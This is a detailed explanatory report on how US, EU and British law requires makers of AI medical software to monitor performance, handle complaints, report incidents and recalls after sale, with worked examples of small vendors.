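Vendors of software outside the device definition have none of the duties described below, which include keeping complaint files and reporting harm and fixes. Software that FDA has chosen not to regulate is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce those duties. Contracts still bind the vendor, and a patient can still sue, but neither obliges the company to look for problems.

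Suppose a small vendor's heart-risk program uses a blood test called BNP, and a customer's laboratory switches to a related test, NT-proBNP, whose results are often several times higher. If the program treats the new results as BNP values, patients' risk scores will jump. FDA's policy would not require the vendor to detect the problem.

FDA recommends that such software come with a plain-language account of how the developer validated it, so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to their patients. The recommendation covers the evidence at launch, so a vendor could satisfy it by carefully describing a study that is no longer relevant.

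### Complaints and corrective action

The maker of a regulated tool must run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing the product, controlling changes and dealing with faults. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced much of the agency's own text on these systems with ISO 13485, an international standard that regulators in other countries also use. The rule took effect on February 2, 2026, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Complaint Handling Guide*.

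Suppose a radiologist at hospital B, where the routing rule broke when a technician renamed the head scans, emails the vendor to say that no flags have appeared for a week. That email is a complaint, and the vendor must review it. If it points to a possible failure to meet the product's specifications, the vendor must investigate or record that it has already investigated a similar complaint. eCFR's *Control of records*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists what the complaint file must contain, including the device and its identifier, the date, the complainant's contact details, the nature of the complaint, any correction and any reply. If the cause could recur, ISO 13485 also requires the vendor to take corrective action and check that it worked.

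Under eCFR's *Requirements for a quality management system*, failing to follow these steps makes a device legally "adulterated" and exposes both the product and the people responsible to regulatory action.

But the process starts with the email, so if the radiologists at hospital B assume that the week has been quiet, the vendor has no complaint to investigate. ISO 13485 requires companies to gather feedback after a product goes on sale, and an FDA inspector can ask how a company does it, but the standard leaves the method largely to the company. A vendor that telephones its customers every six months and records the answers could probably defend that as a procedure, even if neither the vendor nor its customers have compared any of the tool's scores with diagnoses.

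### Reports of harm and reports of fixes

Part 803 of the federal device regulations governs reports of harm, and Part 806 governs reports of corrections and removals. Together they set these deadlines:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Maker | A malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
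| Maker | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | A death that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | The maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| Maker | A correction or removal made to reduce a risk to health | FDA | 10 working days after starting it |

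Hospitals must also send FDA a yearly summary of their reports. They may report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they don't have to. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices have none, so a vendor that sells to family practices can't count on mandatory reports from its customers.

A maker's 30-day reporting period generally starts when any employee learns of a reportable event. If a salesperson hears over lunch that a patient died after the software missed a bleed, the period starts that day. The company must then make a reasonable effort to get the facts, which includes contacting the hospital.

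These rules suit a pump that stops or a catheter that breaks, but they fit poorly with a model whose label lists an expected error rate. The triage tool from the start of the report misses 10 of every 100 bleeds, so a missed bleed is expected behavior. It can still be reportable if the patient died and the miss may have contributed. If the patient was unharmed, the miss is reportable only if it was a malfunction, which the regulation defines as a failure to meet performance specifications or to perform as intended. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75% would arguably qualify, since specifications include the claims on the label. Detecting that fall requires counting misses among many patients with confirmed bleeds, and Part 803 does not require anyone to do this.

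The regulation counts user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm, so reporting requirements can cover misuse. At hospital C, where emergency doctors treat an unflagged scan as clean, both the hospital and the vendor could have to report the death of a patient sent home with a missed bleed. But the hospital would first have to connect the death to the software, and its staff may never hear of a death at home or in another hospital. FDA's incident database is therefore missing cases like this.

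Under Part 806, a vendor must report a correction it makes to a device to reduce a risk to health. If it lowers hospital A's threshold because the tool has been missing bleeds on the new scanner's images, it must report the change, even if it made the change remotely in a few minutes. If an adjustment does not affect health risk, the vendor needs only an internal record explaining why it did not report it. Some model changes also need a new authorization unless FDA agreed to them in advance.

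The two sets of rules give vendors a reason not to check their tools' accuracy. A vendor that checks and finds a decline may have to report a malfunction, then a correction, and explain both to customers, while one that never checks has nothing to report. Good companies check anyway, and a company that ignored warnings would be in a bad position in court, but the reporting rules don't reward vendors for checking or for heeding warnings.

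### Studies that FDA can order

One of the two ways FDA can compel a company to collect data is to make further studies a condition of premarket approval, but very few AI devices go through that process.

FDA can order surveillance of other moderate- and high-risk devices under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if they meet one of several criteria. The most relevant is that the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. After the order, the company has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to begin surveillance. FDA can generally require up to three years of surveillance.

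A sepsis or stroke tool could plausibly meet the test for a section 522 order. But FDA has used these orders mainly for implants such as metal hips and surgical mesh, after evidence of harm had built up. An order for an AI tool would need an earlier sign of trouble, and a product with three customers is unlikely to produce one that FDA can see.

### The extra rules for sepsis software

FDA can set requirements, called special controls, for a single type of moderate-risk device. It did so for sepsis software in April 2024, when it authorized the Prenosis tool. The controls, now in section 880.6316 of the device regulations, apply to every later product of the same type, including Bayesian Health's.

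Most of the requirements concern evidence and labeling before sale, but the last covers the years afterward. The maker must have a "post-market performance management plan" that ensures regular assessment of how the device performs in its intended patients. According to the FDA order, the plan must include methods for detecting changes in performance, finding their sources and judging their effect on safety. It must also include procedures for telling users how well the device currently performs.

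That last duty is useful to hospitals because a customer of an authorized sepsis tool should be able to ask for current accuracy figures. The section on radiology triage software, 892.2080, has no equivalent, so a customer of a triage tool may see no figures newer than those from the original study. That section covers testing and labeling, and only the general rules on complaints and harm apply to the maker beyond that.

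In the sepsis controls, "regular" could mean monthly or yearly. FDA also did not set a minimum number of patients, a drop in accuracy that would oblige the company to act, or a schedule for sending the agency the results. Bayesian Health's plan, as the FDA summary outlines it, covers accuracy per hospital stay and per flag but is just as vague on these points.

Another control requires makers to provide separate results for each study site. Bayesian Health should therefore have the separate figures that its public summary pools, and a hospital can ask for them before signing.

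Measuring accuracy also requires confirmed cases. At the 3% sepsis rate in Bayesian Health's study, collecting 50 cases for a repeat check would take about 1,700 hospital stays. If the tool caught 79% of those cases, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. A company could run that check every quarter, comply fully with its plan and still miss a drop from 79% to 70%.

### The 2025 draft guidance

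FDA's broadest proposal on monitoring is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft published in January 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the draft's approach as covering a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. Much of the draft concerns what to put in an application.

One part describes a performance monitoring plan that a company can submit with its application. The plan would explain how the company will collect and analyze data to identify changes in the model's performance and their possible causes, deploy updates and corrections in good time, and tell users what it has found. These elements are close to those of the sepsis control, extended to AI devices in general.

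FDA's draft guidance addresses companies that choose to use monitoring to control their products' risks. A company that can show its device is safe enough without a monitoring plan could leave the plan out. Even the final guidance would be a recommendation, since FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties by itself. A plan becomes binding when FDA writes it into a special control or a condition of approval.

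The draft has also moved slowly. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. MedTech Dive reported in spring 2026 that Michelle Tarver, head of FDA's device center, still planned to issue it. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it was still not final by October 2, but that FDA had moved it up to its top priorities for the following 12 months. FDA is addressing generative AI separately.

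### The dispute over who should measure

In September 2025, with the draft still pending, FDA requested comment on measuring how AI devices perform in everyday use. The agency asked which metrics people rely on, where the data come from, what should trigger a response and how users' behavior changes over time. It did not propose any requirements.

The replies divided largely according to who would have to do the work. Patient groups favored firmer duties and more openness. Patients often don't know that software has influenced their care, and they cannot check it. Hospitals wanted makers to do more of the work. The American Hospital Association argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in models they cannot inspect, and that small and rural hospitals lack the staff for it. Device makers preferred to build on the existing quality rules and to match any monitoring to a product's risk. They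 objected that a uniform requirement would burden low-risk tools, and that hospitals hold much of the necessary data.

The makers are right about the data, and no rule obliges a hospital to hand it over. Their confidence in the quality rules seems less justified, because those rules mostly respond to problems that somebody has already noticed. The hospitals have a good case on inspection, but checking whether flagged patients turned out to be ill requires the records and someone with time to review them, not a look inside the model.

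A rule that made makers do all the measuring would also be harder on small companies. A company with 300 hospitals could leave out the 20 that refuse to share outcomes and still have plenty of data, while a company with three would need all of them to cooperate.

FDA has begun to pay for some monitoring itself. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a short item on a physician's website, reported in December that the agency had hired ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety organization, to develop a surveillance system for AI. The contract has changed little for vendors so far.

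### A ten-person company

Suppose the brain-bleed company has ten employees and its three hospitals each scan 500 heads a month. If one scan in ten shows a bleed and the tool catches 90% of them, it misses five bleeds a month at each hospital, or 180 a year across the three. The radiologists find nearly all of these when they read the scans, and most patients come to no harm. In a typical year the company might receive four complaints. It investigates them, decides whether any is reportable and files the paperwork on time.

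Then a new scanner at hospital A lowers the tool's sensitivity there to 80%. The tool now misses ten bleeds a month, which is 60 more a year. The radiologists see occasional unflagged bleeds, as they did before. The company may or may not get a fifth complaint, and its files could pass an FDA inspection even though one of its three customers has twice as many misses as before.

Some of the company's duties take less work if it is small. With fewer customers, it has fewer complaints to investigate, fewer possible reports of harm and fewer sites to notify about a fix. ISO 13485 also allows a small organization to run a simpler quality system than a large one, so its procedures can be short.

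Other duties are the same for small companies. A company needs written procedures for design changes, complaints, corrective action and reporting before it receives its first complaint. It must hold management reviews and internal audits, and because auditors may not audit their own work, a company with one quality specialist will probably have to train a colleague or hire an outsider. Small companies also get no extra time to report. The 30-day deadline after learning of a death applies even if the only person who knows Part 803 is on holiday. Fee reductions for small businesses lower the cost of applications to FDA but not the cost of this work.

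If the company sold a sepsis tool, it would also need a performance plan, a duty that is harder for smaller companies to meet. Detecting a given drop in accuracy takes the same number of confirmed cases whether a vendor has three hospitals or 300. A vendor with 300 can ask each for a few cases, but the ten-person company must ask each of its three customers for a hundred times as many, and it has no legal right to any of them.

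## What European and British law requires after a tool is on the market

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, requires makers of all medical devices to look for problems after sale. Great Britain adopted similar rules in June 2025. Both systems let the maker choose most of what it measures, and neither gives the maker a right to data on patients' outcomes. In the United States, regular accuracy checks are compulsory only where FDA has written them into the rules for a type of device, as it did for sepsis software.

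Suppose a twelve-person company makes software that rates photographs of moles. A family doctor photographs a mole through a magnifying lens, and the software returns "refer" or "no referral needed". Thirty practices in Germany and England use it on 8,000 moles a year.

### How Rule 11 classifies software

The MDR sorts devices into four classes of rising risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that could follow from a decision it informs.

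| Software's role | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs diagnosis or treatment decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Informs diagnosis or treatment decisions that could cause serious harm or lead to an operation | IIb |
| Informs other diagnosis or treatment decisions | IIa |
| Monitors the body's functions | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
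| Anything else | I |

Read literally, the rule would put the mole software in Class III, because a missed melanoma can kill. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how much the software's answer influences the diagnosis, so a product that supports a doctor's judgment can be in a lower class than one that makes the diagnosis. This example assumes that the company and its notified body agree on Class IIb.

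The maker of Class I software declares on its own that the product meets the law. For higher classes, a notified body must agree first, and it then audits the company at least once a year. The class also determines how often the company must write safety reports and whether the product counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

### The surveillance plan

Article 83 of the MDR requires makers to collect and analyze data on a device's quality, performance and safety "actively and systematically" for as long as the device is in use. Only waiting for complaints, as the brain-bleed company in the previous section could, would not comply.

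Article 84 requires a written plan that names the sources the company will use, including complaints, the medical literature and public information about similar devices. The plan must also set indicators, with threshold values at which the company will reconsider whether the product's benefits still outweigh its risks. FDA's sepsis rule has no such requirement. The company chooses its own indicators, however, so the mole company could pick complaints per thousand photographs, which is a poor measure of missed cancers.

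The plan must also include post-market clinical follow-up, which means collecting clinical data on the product in use, or give a reason why the company does not need it. For the mole company, the natural study would follow patients the software did not refer. Suppose 2% of the 8,000 moles are melanomas, and the software catches 95% of them and correctly clears 80% of the harmless moles. It would miss eight melanomas a year among the roughly 6,280 patients it did not refer. If the company followed 500 of those patients, it would have about an even chance of finding no missed melanomas.

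Makers of Class I products must write a surveillance report under Article 85, update it when necessary and show it to the authorities on request. For the other classes, Article 86 requires a periodic safety update report, updated at least every two years for IIa and every year for IIb and III. This report covers the surveillance findings, the balance of benefit and risk, sales and an estimate of who uses the product. The notified body can see it, but the MDR does not entitle customers to a copy.

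The EU Medical Device Regulation makes few allowances for a company's size. The surveillance system must be proportionate to the product's risk, which doesn't depend on how large the manufacturer is. Larger firms must employ someone to be responsible for compliance, but small firms may use an outside expert instead.

### Incident deadlines

Under Article 87 a maker must report a serious incident to the national authority within these limits, counted in calendar days from when it learns of the event:

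| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| Death, or a serious deterioration in health that nobody anticipated | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The US FDA gives companies 30 days to file most reports. The European definition of a serious incident includes events that indirectly harmed a patient or might have done so. A company that is unsure whether an event qualifies must report it anyway. Companies must also tell the authority about a safety fix before making it, except in an emergency.

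A missed melanoma is an awkward case under Article 87, which exempts expected side effects from reporting if the maker has clearly documented them in the product information and quantified them in its technical file. The mole company could argue that each miss is exempt because it has documented its miss rate. The argument is weak when a patient's cancer has spread, and most regulatory advisers would probably tell the company to report.

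The MDR requires governments to encourage doctors and hospitals to report, but doctors and hospitals have no duty under it to report anything. Some countries have added their own reporting duties.

### Trend reports and the missing baseline

Article 88 requires makers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could upset the balance of benefit and risk. An incident report requires at least one patient who was harmed or nearly harmed, but a trend report can come earlier. For example, if the mole software starts misreading pictures from a new phone, the first sign may be a run of needless but harmless referrals.

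To know that a rate has risen, the company needs a baseline. Under the MDR, this is the "foreseeable" frequency over a set period, which the company must state in its technical file.

Suppose the file predicts four complaints a year about needless referrals. Chance alone will produce eight or more complaints in slightly more than 5% of years and nine or more in about 2%. At the usual 5% cut-off, the company therefore needs nine complaints to show a significant increase. If the true rate doubled to eight a year, the company would get nine or more in only about 41% of years. A company with 100 times as many customers would expect 400 complaints, and a rise of about 9% would be significant.

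The figure of four is also little more than a guess. If the company tested its software on 600 moles before sale and saw no such fault, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200, or 40 a year at 8,000 moles. The company could use its first year of complaints as the baseline, but if the product was already doing worse than it should, the company would miss the problem. Article 88 also accepts a baseline for a whole group of similar devices, but competitors keep their complaint files private.

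EU law on laboratory tests goes further than the MDR by requiring makers to report a significant increase in expected wrong results compared with the test's stated performance. Article 88 of the MDR does not require this, so an increase in an AI tool's ordinary errors triggers a trend report only if the errors count as incidents or side effects.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering all industries, puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if a notified body has to check it, so the mole software qualifies but a Class I product does not.

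Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to check that the system still meets the Act's standards, including those for accuracy and human oversight. A device maker can add this monitoring to its existing surveillance plan. The data may come from customers, and Article 26 requires hospitals and practices to monitor high-risk systems according to the maker's instructions and to inform the maker where relevant. The Act does not oblige them to hand over diagnoses, so the mole company could still spend a year asking for biopsy results and get none.

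Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies report injuries under the MDR. If the mole software missed melanomas far more often on dark skin, the company might also have to report that as discrimination.

Checking for such a gap requires sensitive data, like patients' ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets makers of high-risk systems process such data to detect bias if anonymous or synthetic data are not sufficient. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass them to other parties. The ban on sharing could make it hard for a twelve-person company to have an outside statistician do the analysis.

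The July regulation also delayed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. The delay covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets most of the duties, but not Articles 72 and 73, which formally began to apply in August 2026. The most natural reading is that these two articles have no effect on medical devices until 2028, because no device can count as high-risk before then.

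Products on the market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason not to update them. If the mole software's accuracy falls in 2029, the company could retrain the model and risk having to comply with the whole Act, or leave it alone and stay exempt. That risk depends on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals.

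Small firms get some relief:

- They may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.
- They may run a simpler quality system, an option the Act first gave only to firms with fewer than ten staff.
- Where the Act caps a fine at either a fixed sum or a share of turnover, they face the lower of the two. For breaches of a maker's main duties the caps are €15 million and 3%, so a company with €2 million in sales would risk at most €60,000.
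- By September 2027 the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template that makers can choose to use. The original Act would have made a template binding.

Only firms without "partner" or "linked" enterprises can use the simpler quality system. Under the EU's definition of a small firm, a company that owns 25% or more of another generally counts as its partner, with exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds and universities. A start-up with twelve staff that sold a 30% stake to a large device maker would therefore no longer qualify.

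The European Union also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission cannot use this power to limit Articles 26, 72 or 73, so makers and hospitals would keep their monitoring duties. The separate reform of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) could still remove those duties for medical devices.

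### The device reform

In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the MDR and to the law on laboratory tests. The proposal would end fixed five-year recertification and relax classification for certain devices (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). It would also change makers' safety reporting, allow notified bodies to audit less often in some cases, and limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

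None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, recorded broad support among national governments but no common position. Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported that the committee kept most of the Commission's text. The full Parliament plans to vote in early 2027. The mole company therefore has to prepare for Article 72 without knowing whether it will ever apply to its product.

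### Great Britain since June 2025

British device law still rests on EU directives that the MDR replaced, so it lacks the MDR's Rule 11. A maker can often put AI software in Class I, register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and sell it without any outside check. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

The surveillance rules that took effect on June 16, 2025 brought Britain's requirements after sale close to the MDR's. Makers must have a surveillance plan, report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days, and report trends. Makers of Class I products must update their surveillance report at least every three years. The rules also cover products with a European CE mark on the British market.

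These requirements do not cover software that is not a medical device. MHRA guidance from 2026 excludes products that only transcribe and summarize consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A hospital that buys one has to arrange its own checks.

In September 2026 a commission that the MHRA had set up a year earlier recommended changing much of this system. Under its main proposal, described in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would go into use under close supervision and gain fuller authorization if they prove safe and work well in practice. The commission also wants continuous monitoring of all AI devices, a public way to look up safety information and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

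These are recommendations, and Britain has no staged authorization yet. The government promised a formal response at a later date.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's view that nobody has a good understanding of the risks and benefits of Class I AI products, because makers place so many products in that class themselves. The commission said some may need more than self-registration. It wants contracts between makers and hospitals to set out both sides' responsibilities, and a process for makers to report a decline in performance. Such contracts could help a small vendor more than any new reporting form, because they could oblige the hospital to supply outcome data.

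The staged route would have drawbacks for small companies because it would rely on hospitals that can show they are ready to run AI safely, and those will mostly be large hospitals with data teams. A vendor could get good evidence from them and still know little about how well its product works in a small practice. The accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied with the kind of patients each hospital treated, and a skin-lesion tool's accuracy might too.

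### One company's year

Suppose the mole company registered its software in Britain as Class I before it obtained its European certificate for Class IIb. A year might go like this:

| Month | Event | Duties in Germany | Duties in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Annual audit | Show the notified body the plan and the data | No audit |
| April | Doctors complain that pictures from new phones lead to needless referrals | Investigate and add to the trend count | Same |
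| June | A patient whom the software did not refer has a melanoma that has spread | Report within 15 days, or 10 if the patient dies | Same, to the MHRA |
| September | The company corrects how the software handles dark pictures, to avoid more missed melanomas | Tell the authority first, warn customers and check whether the notified body must approve the change | Tell the MHRA and warn customers |
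| December | Year's end | Update the safety report and the clinical follow-up | Usually nothing, as the report is due every three years |

The company needs nearly the same incident procedures in the EU and Britain. In Britain it avoids the audits, the notified body's fees and most of the periodic reporting, but no outsider will check whether the indicators in its monitoring plan make sense unless the MHRA decides to.

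Neither country's rules would have uncovered the June case if the practice had not called. The patient might have moved, or a hospital might have found the cancer without knowing that software had rated the mole. The German half of the company has a follow-up study that could find such cases, but a sample of 500 patients will often include none.

### Small firms and patient protection

Device makers argue that the regulatory burden drives small firms out of the market, and the Council's report partly supports this. According to the report, shortages appeared and makers withdrew critical devices after the MDR began to apply, and lawmakers have extended the transition periods several times. Patients also lose when a useful product disappears. But the report covers medical devices in general, and a software company with one product may fare better or worse than a maker of hundreds of surgical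 instruments.

The Commission expects its reform to save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). That total covers the whole industry. It doesn't show what a notified body charges a twelve-person software company or how long the company waits for a certificate, the figures that would settle whether the burden is too heavy. The Commission published an analysis of the savings but no full impact assessment, which it considered unnecessary because the main features of the law would stay the same, so any added risk to patients has not been quantified.

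The other side includes TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection organizations. It warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both sides have a financial interest, since some of TÜV-Verband's members earn money from those checks and device makers save money without them. Several governments have raised a similar concern in the Council, where they support the changes to surveillance but worry about the combined effect of all the simplifications.

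That worry seems justified, because if certificates no longer expire and auditors come less often, a maker's own surveillance becomes the main way to learn that a product has got worse. Small firms most need relief from the cost of getting and keeping a certificate, and lawmakers can reduce that cost without reducing what a company has to measure afterward. The proposed fee cuts for small makers would do this, although some governments worry about the finances of notified bodies, several of which are small businesses themselves.

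Industry feared that AI products would need separate certification under the AI Act. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argued that the specialized bodies that already certify devices should also check the AI requirements. The July regulation largely adopts this approach, so the mole company should be able to use one notified body for both device law and the AI Act. That body must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 2028.

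In Britain, most complaints are that the rules do too little. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. Of the respondents, 73% did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on surveillance after sale. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figures are weak evidence of general opinion. But they suggest that the surveillance rules, then about half a year old, had not reassured people who follow the subject closely.

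Stricter enforcement would help only if regilators have the staff for it. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) observed that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to everyday use during 2026. Harvey argued that patients and developers will benefit only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. For a company with thirty customers, the company and the practices that use its software would most likely pay. European and British rules set out what the company must do, but it has to negotiate with each practice over who collects the biopsy results.

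## Incident reports and recalls

When nobody collects data on a tool's outcomes, the public evidence of its failures is mostly incident reports and recalls. FDA publishes both, but a hospital that looks up a small vendor's product will usually find neither. That may mean the product works well, or that nobody reported its errors to FDA.

### A missed bleed on its way to the database

Suppose the triage tool at hospital A misses a bleed on an image from the new scanner. The score falls just below the threshold, so the tool doesn't flag the scan, and the radiologist opens it 70 minutes later, in its normal place in the queue.

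When software fails to flag a bleed that the radiologist then sees, the error can still go unnoticed, because the radiologist has to remember in the middle of a shift that a flag should have appeared. If the radiologist also misses the bleed, nobody knows that the software made an error. The patient-safety nonprofit ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders, and asked whether they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. About 31% had, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure.

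For the incident to be reported, someone then has to blame the software. If the patient got worse during the 70 minutes, a review will find that a full waiting room and one radiologist on duty are enough to explain it. Even when an injury is obvious, the software's role can be disputed. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. FDA had received eight reports of malfunction or injury in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 since, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Two patients who had strokes are suing. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI or the system caused any injury. The reports don't show how many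 operations used TruDi in either period, so they can't settle the dispute.

Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but a bleed found late without lasting harm is neither. The hospital or a doctor may report it voluntarily, but doing so takes time and may lead to awkward questions. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026), its yearly list of ten patient safety concerns, ranks failure to recognize and report harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth.

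If the radiologist does email the vendor, the vendor judges whether the miss was a malfunction. Because the tool's label allows for some misses, the vendor can reasonably close the case. Makers have a lot of discretion in these judgments. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had overlooked abnormal rhythms or pauses, and told Reuters that the device had missed only one. It declined to explain fully what had happened in the others.

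If the vendor files a report, the form classifies the event as a death, injury or malfunction. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the form has no category for drift. The vendor could describe the new scanner in the free text, but a researcher would have to read the report to find that description.

Europe's records are even harder to search. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed databases from 20 regulators and found that most do not mark which devices use AI. EU countries still keep separate safety databases, and Britain's public register of devices does not show product names. If the mole company from the previous section issued one warning in Germany and another in England, a buyer might find only one.

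### Nine hundred reports, mostly about two products

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, FDA's incident database, for reports on 823 AI devices that the agency had cleared from 2010 through 2023, and found 943. Two product codes accounted for 63% of the reports. One, with 319 reports, covers a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes, and the other, with 275, covers DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but in its table the top four product codes account for 82%.

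Neither product works much like a tool that reads scans or predicts sepsis. The product code for radiology triage software, which the brain-bleed company sells, had two reports in 14 years, while radiotherapy planning software had 48.

A product can have many incident reports without being bad. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two companies may be more diligent about reporting. Glucose monitors are also unusually likely to attract complaints, probably because patients use them every day and can repeat a reading that looks wrong. Some of the complaints were due to user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip.

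The labels on the reports are unreliable too. Two of the 943 reports described the deaths of people who used the glucose monitor, but neither family member who called the company attributed the death to the device. In one injury report, HeartFlow's heart-scan analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed an urgent heart procedure. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software.

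Many fields were empty:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Of the details missing from incident reports, location matters most for AI tools. If every report of a bleed missed by the triage tool came from hospital A, the scanner there would be an obvious possible cause, but without locations the misses would look unrelated.

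Some faults would not show up even on a perfectly completed form, because a report describes one patient and calibration can only be judged across a group. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The tool is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because one in five people with an 80% risk should turn out healthy.

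Other researchers have tried to separate the AI's faults from other device faults. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports, of which 108 might have involved the AI and 148 contained too little information to tell. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on FDA's AI list. That total includes faults unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable on an AI-equipped ultrasound machine. At least 115 of the reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

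Most devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events across 36 devices, which made up about 5% of its sample. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, listed ten product codes for standalone AI software, covering 244 devices, and found no reports or recalls for any of them. That count is slightly too low, because Babic and colleagues found two reports for one of the ten, the triage code. Two is still very few for a type of software that now has 83 authorized products.

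Hardian Health considered three explanations for the lack of incident reports, which were that nobody uses these products, that they never fail, or that nobody reports the failures. It settled on the last. That is probably right, though some reports are missing because many errors never become legally reportable. HeartFlow's record supports this explanation. The company regularly reviews its own results and sends possible misses to FDA, and its product code has 137 reports and no recalls in Hardian Health's count. A buyer who ranked vendors by fewest reports would put HeartFlow near the bottom despite this monitoring.

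### Recalls of AI devices

The FDA defines a recall as a company's correction or removal of a product that breaks the laws the agency enforces. For software, the correction can be an update, and the hospital may keep using the product throughout.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices then on FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them (6.3%). Each pairing of a recall number and a device counted as one event, so a fault shared by four products could count four times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delayed or lost function for 44. Companies had not yet resolved 108 of the recalls, including 20 that were more than three years old.

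About 43% of the recall events (79 of 182) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). But only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year, and 8.2% had one within five years.

Lee and colleagues think 510(k) review may miss early failures because it doesn't require tests on patients. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because nobody requires them. He suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the maker had published no clinical data and no proof that the device works in practice.

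Early recalls may also reflect when companies look for problems. The vendor's engineers and the hospital's staff pay the most attention to a new tool when it is installed. Fewer people are watching if its performance declines in the third year, after a scanner change.

The causes makers give fit this reading. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, tallied 162 recalls of AI devices. Makers blamed software design for 68 of them (42%) and were still investigating 37 (23%). FDA's list of causes includes "software in the use environment", the closest match for a tool that fails because the hospital around it has changed. Makers chose this cause for 93 recalls of medical software in general but for none of the AI recalls. Either hospital changes have never caused an AI recall, which would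 be surprising, or companies tend to find only the faults they introduced themselves.

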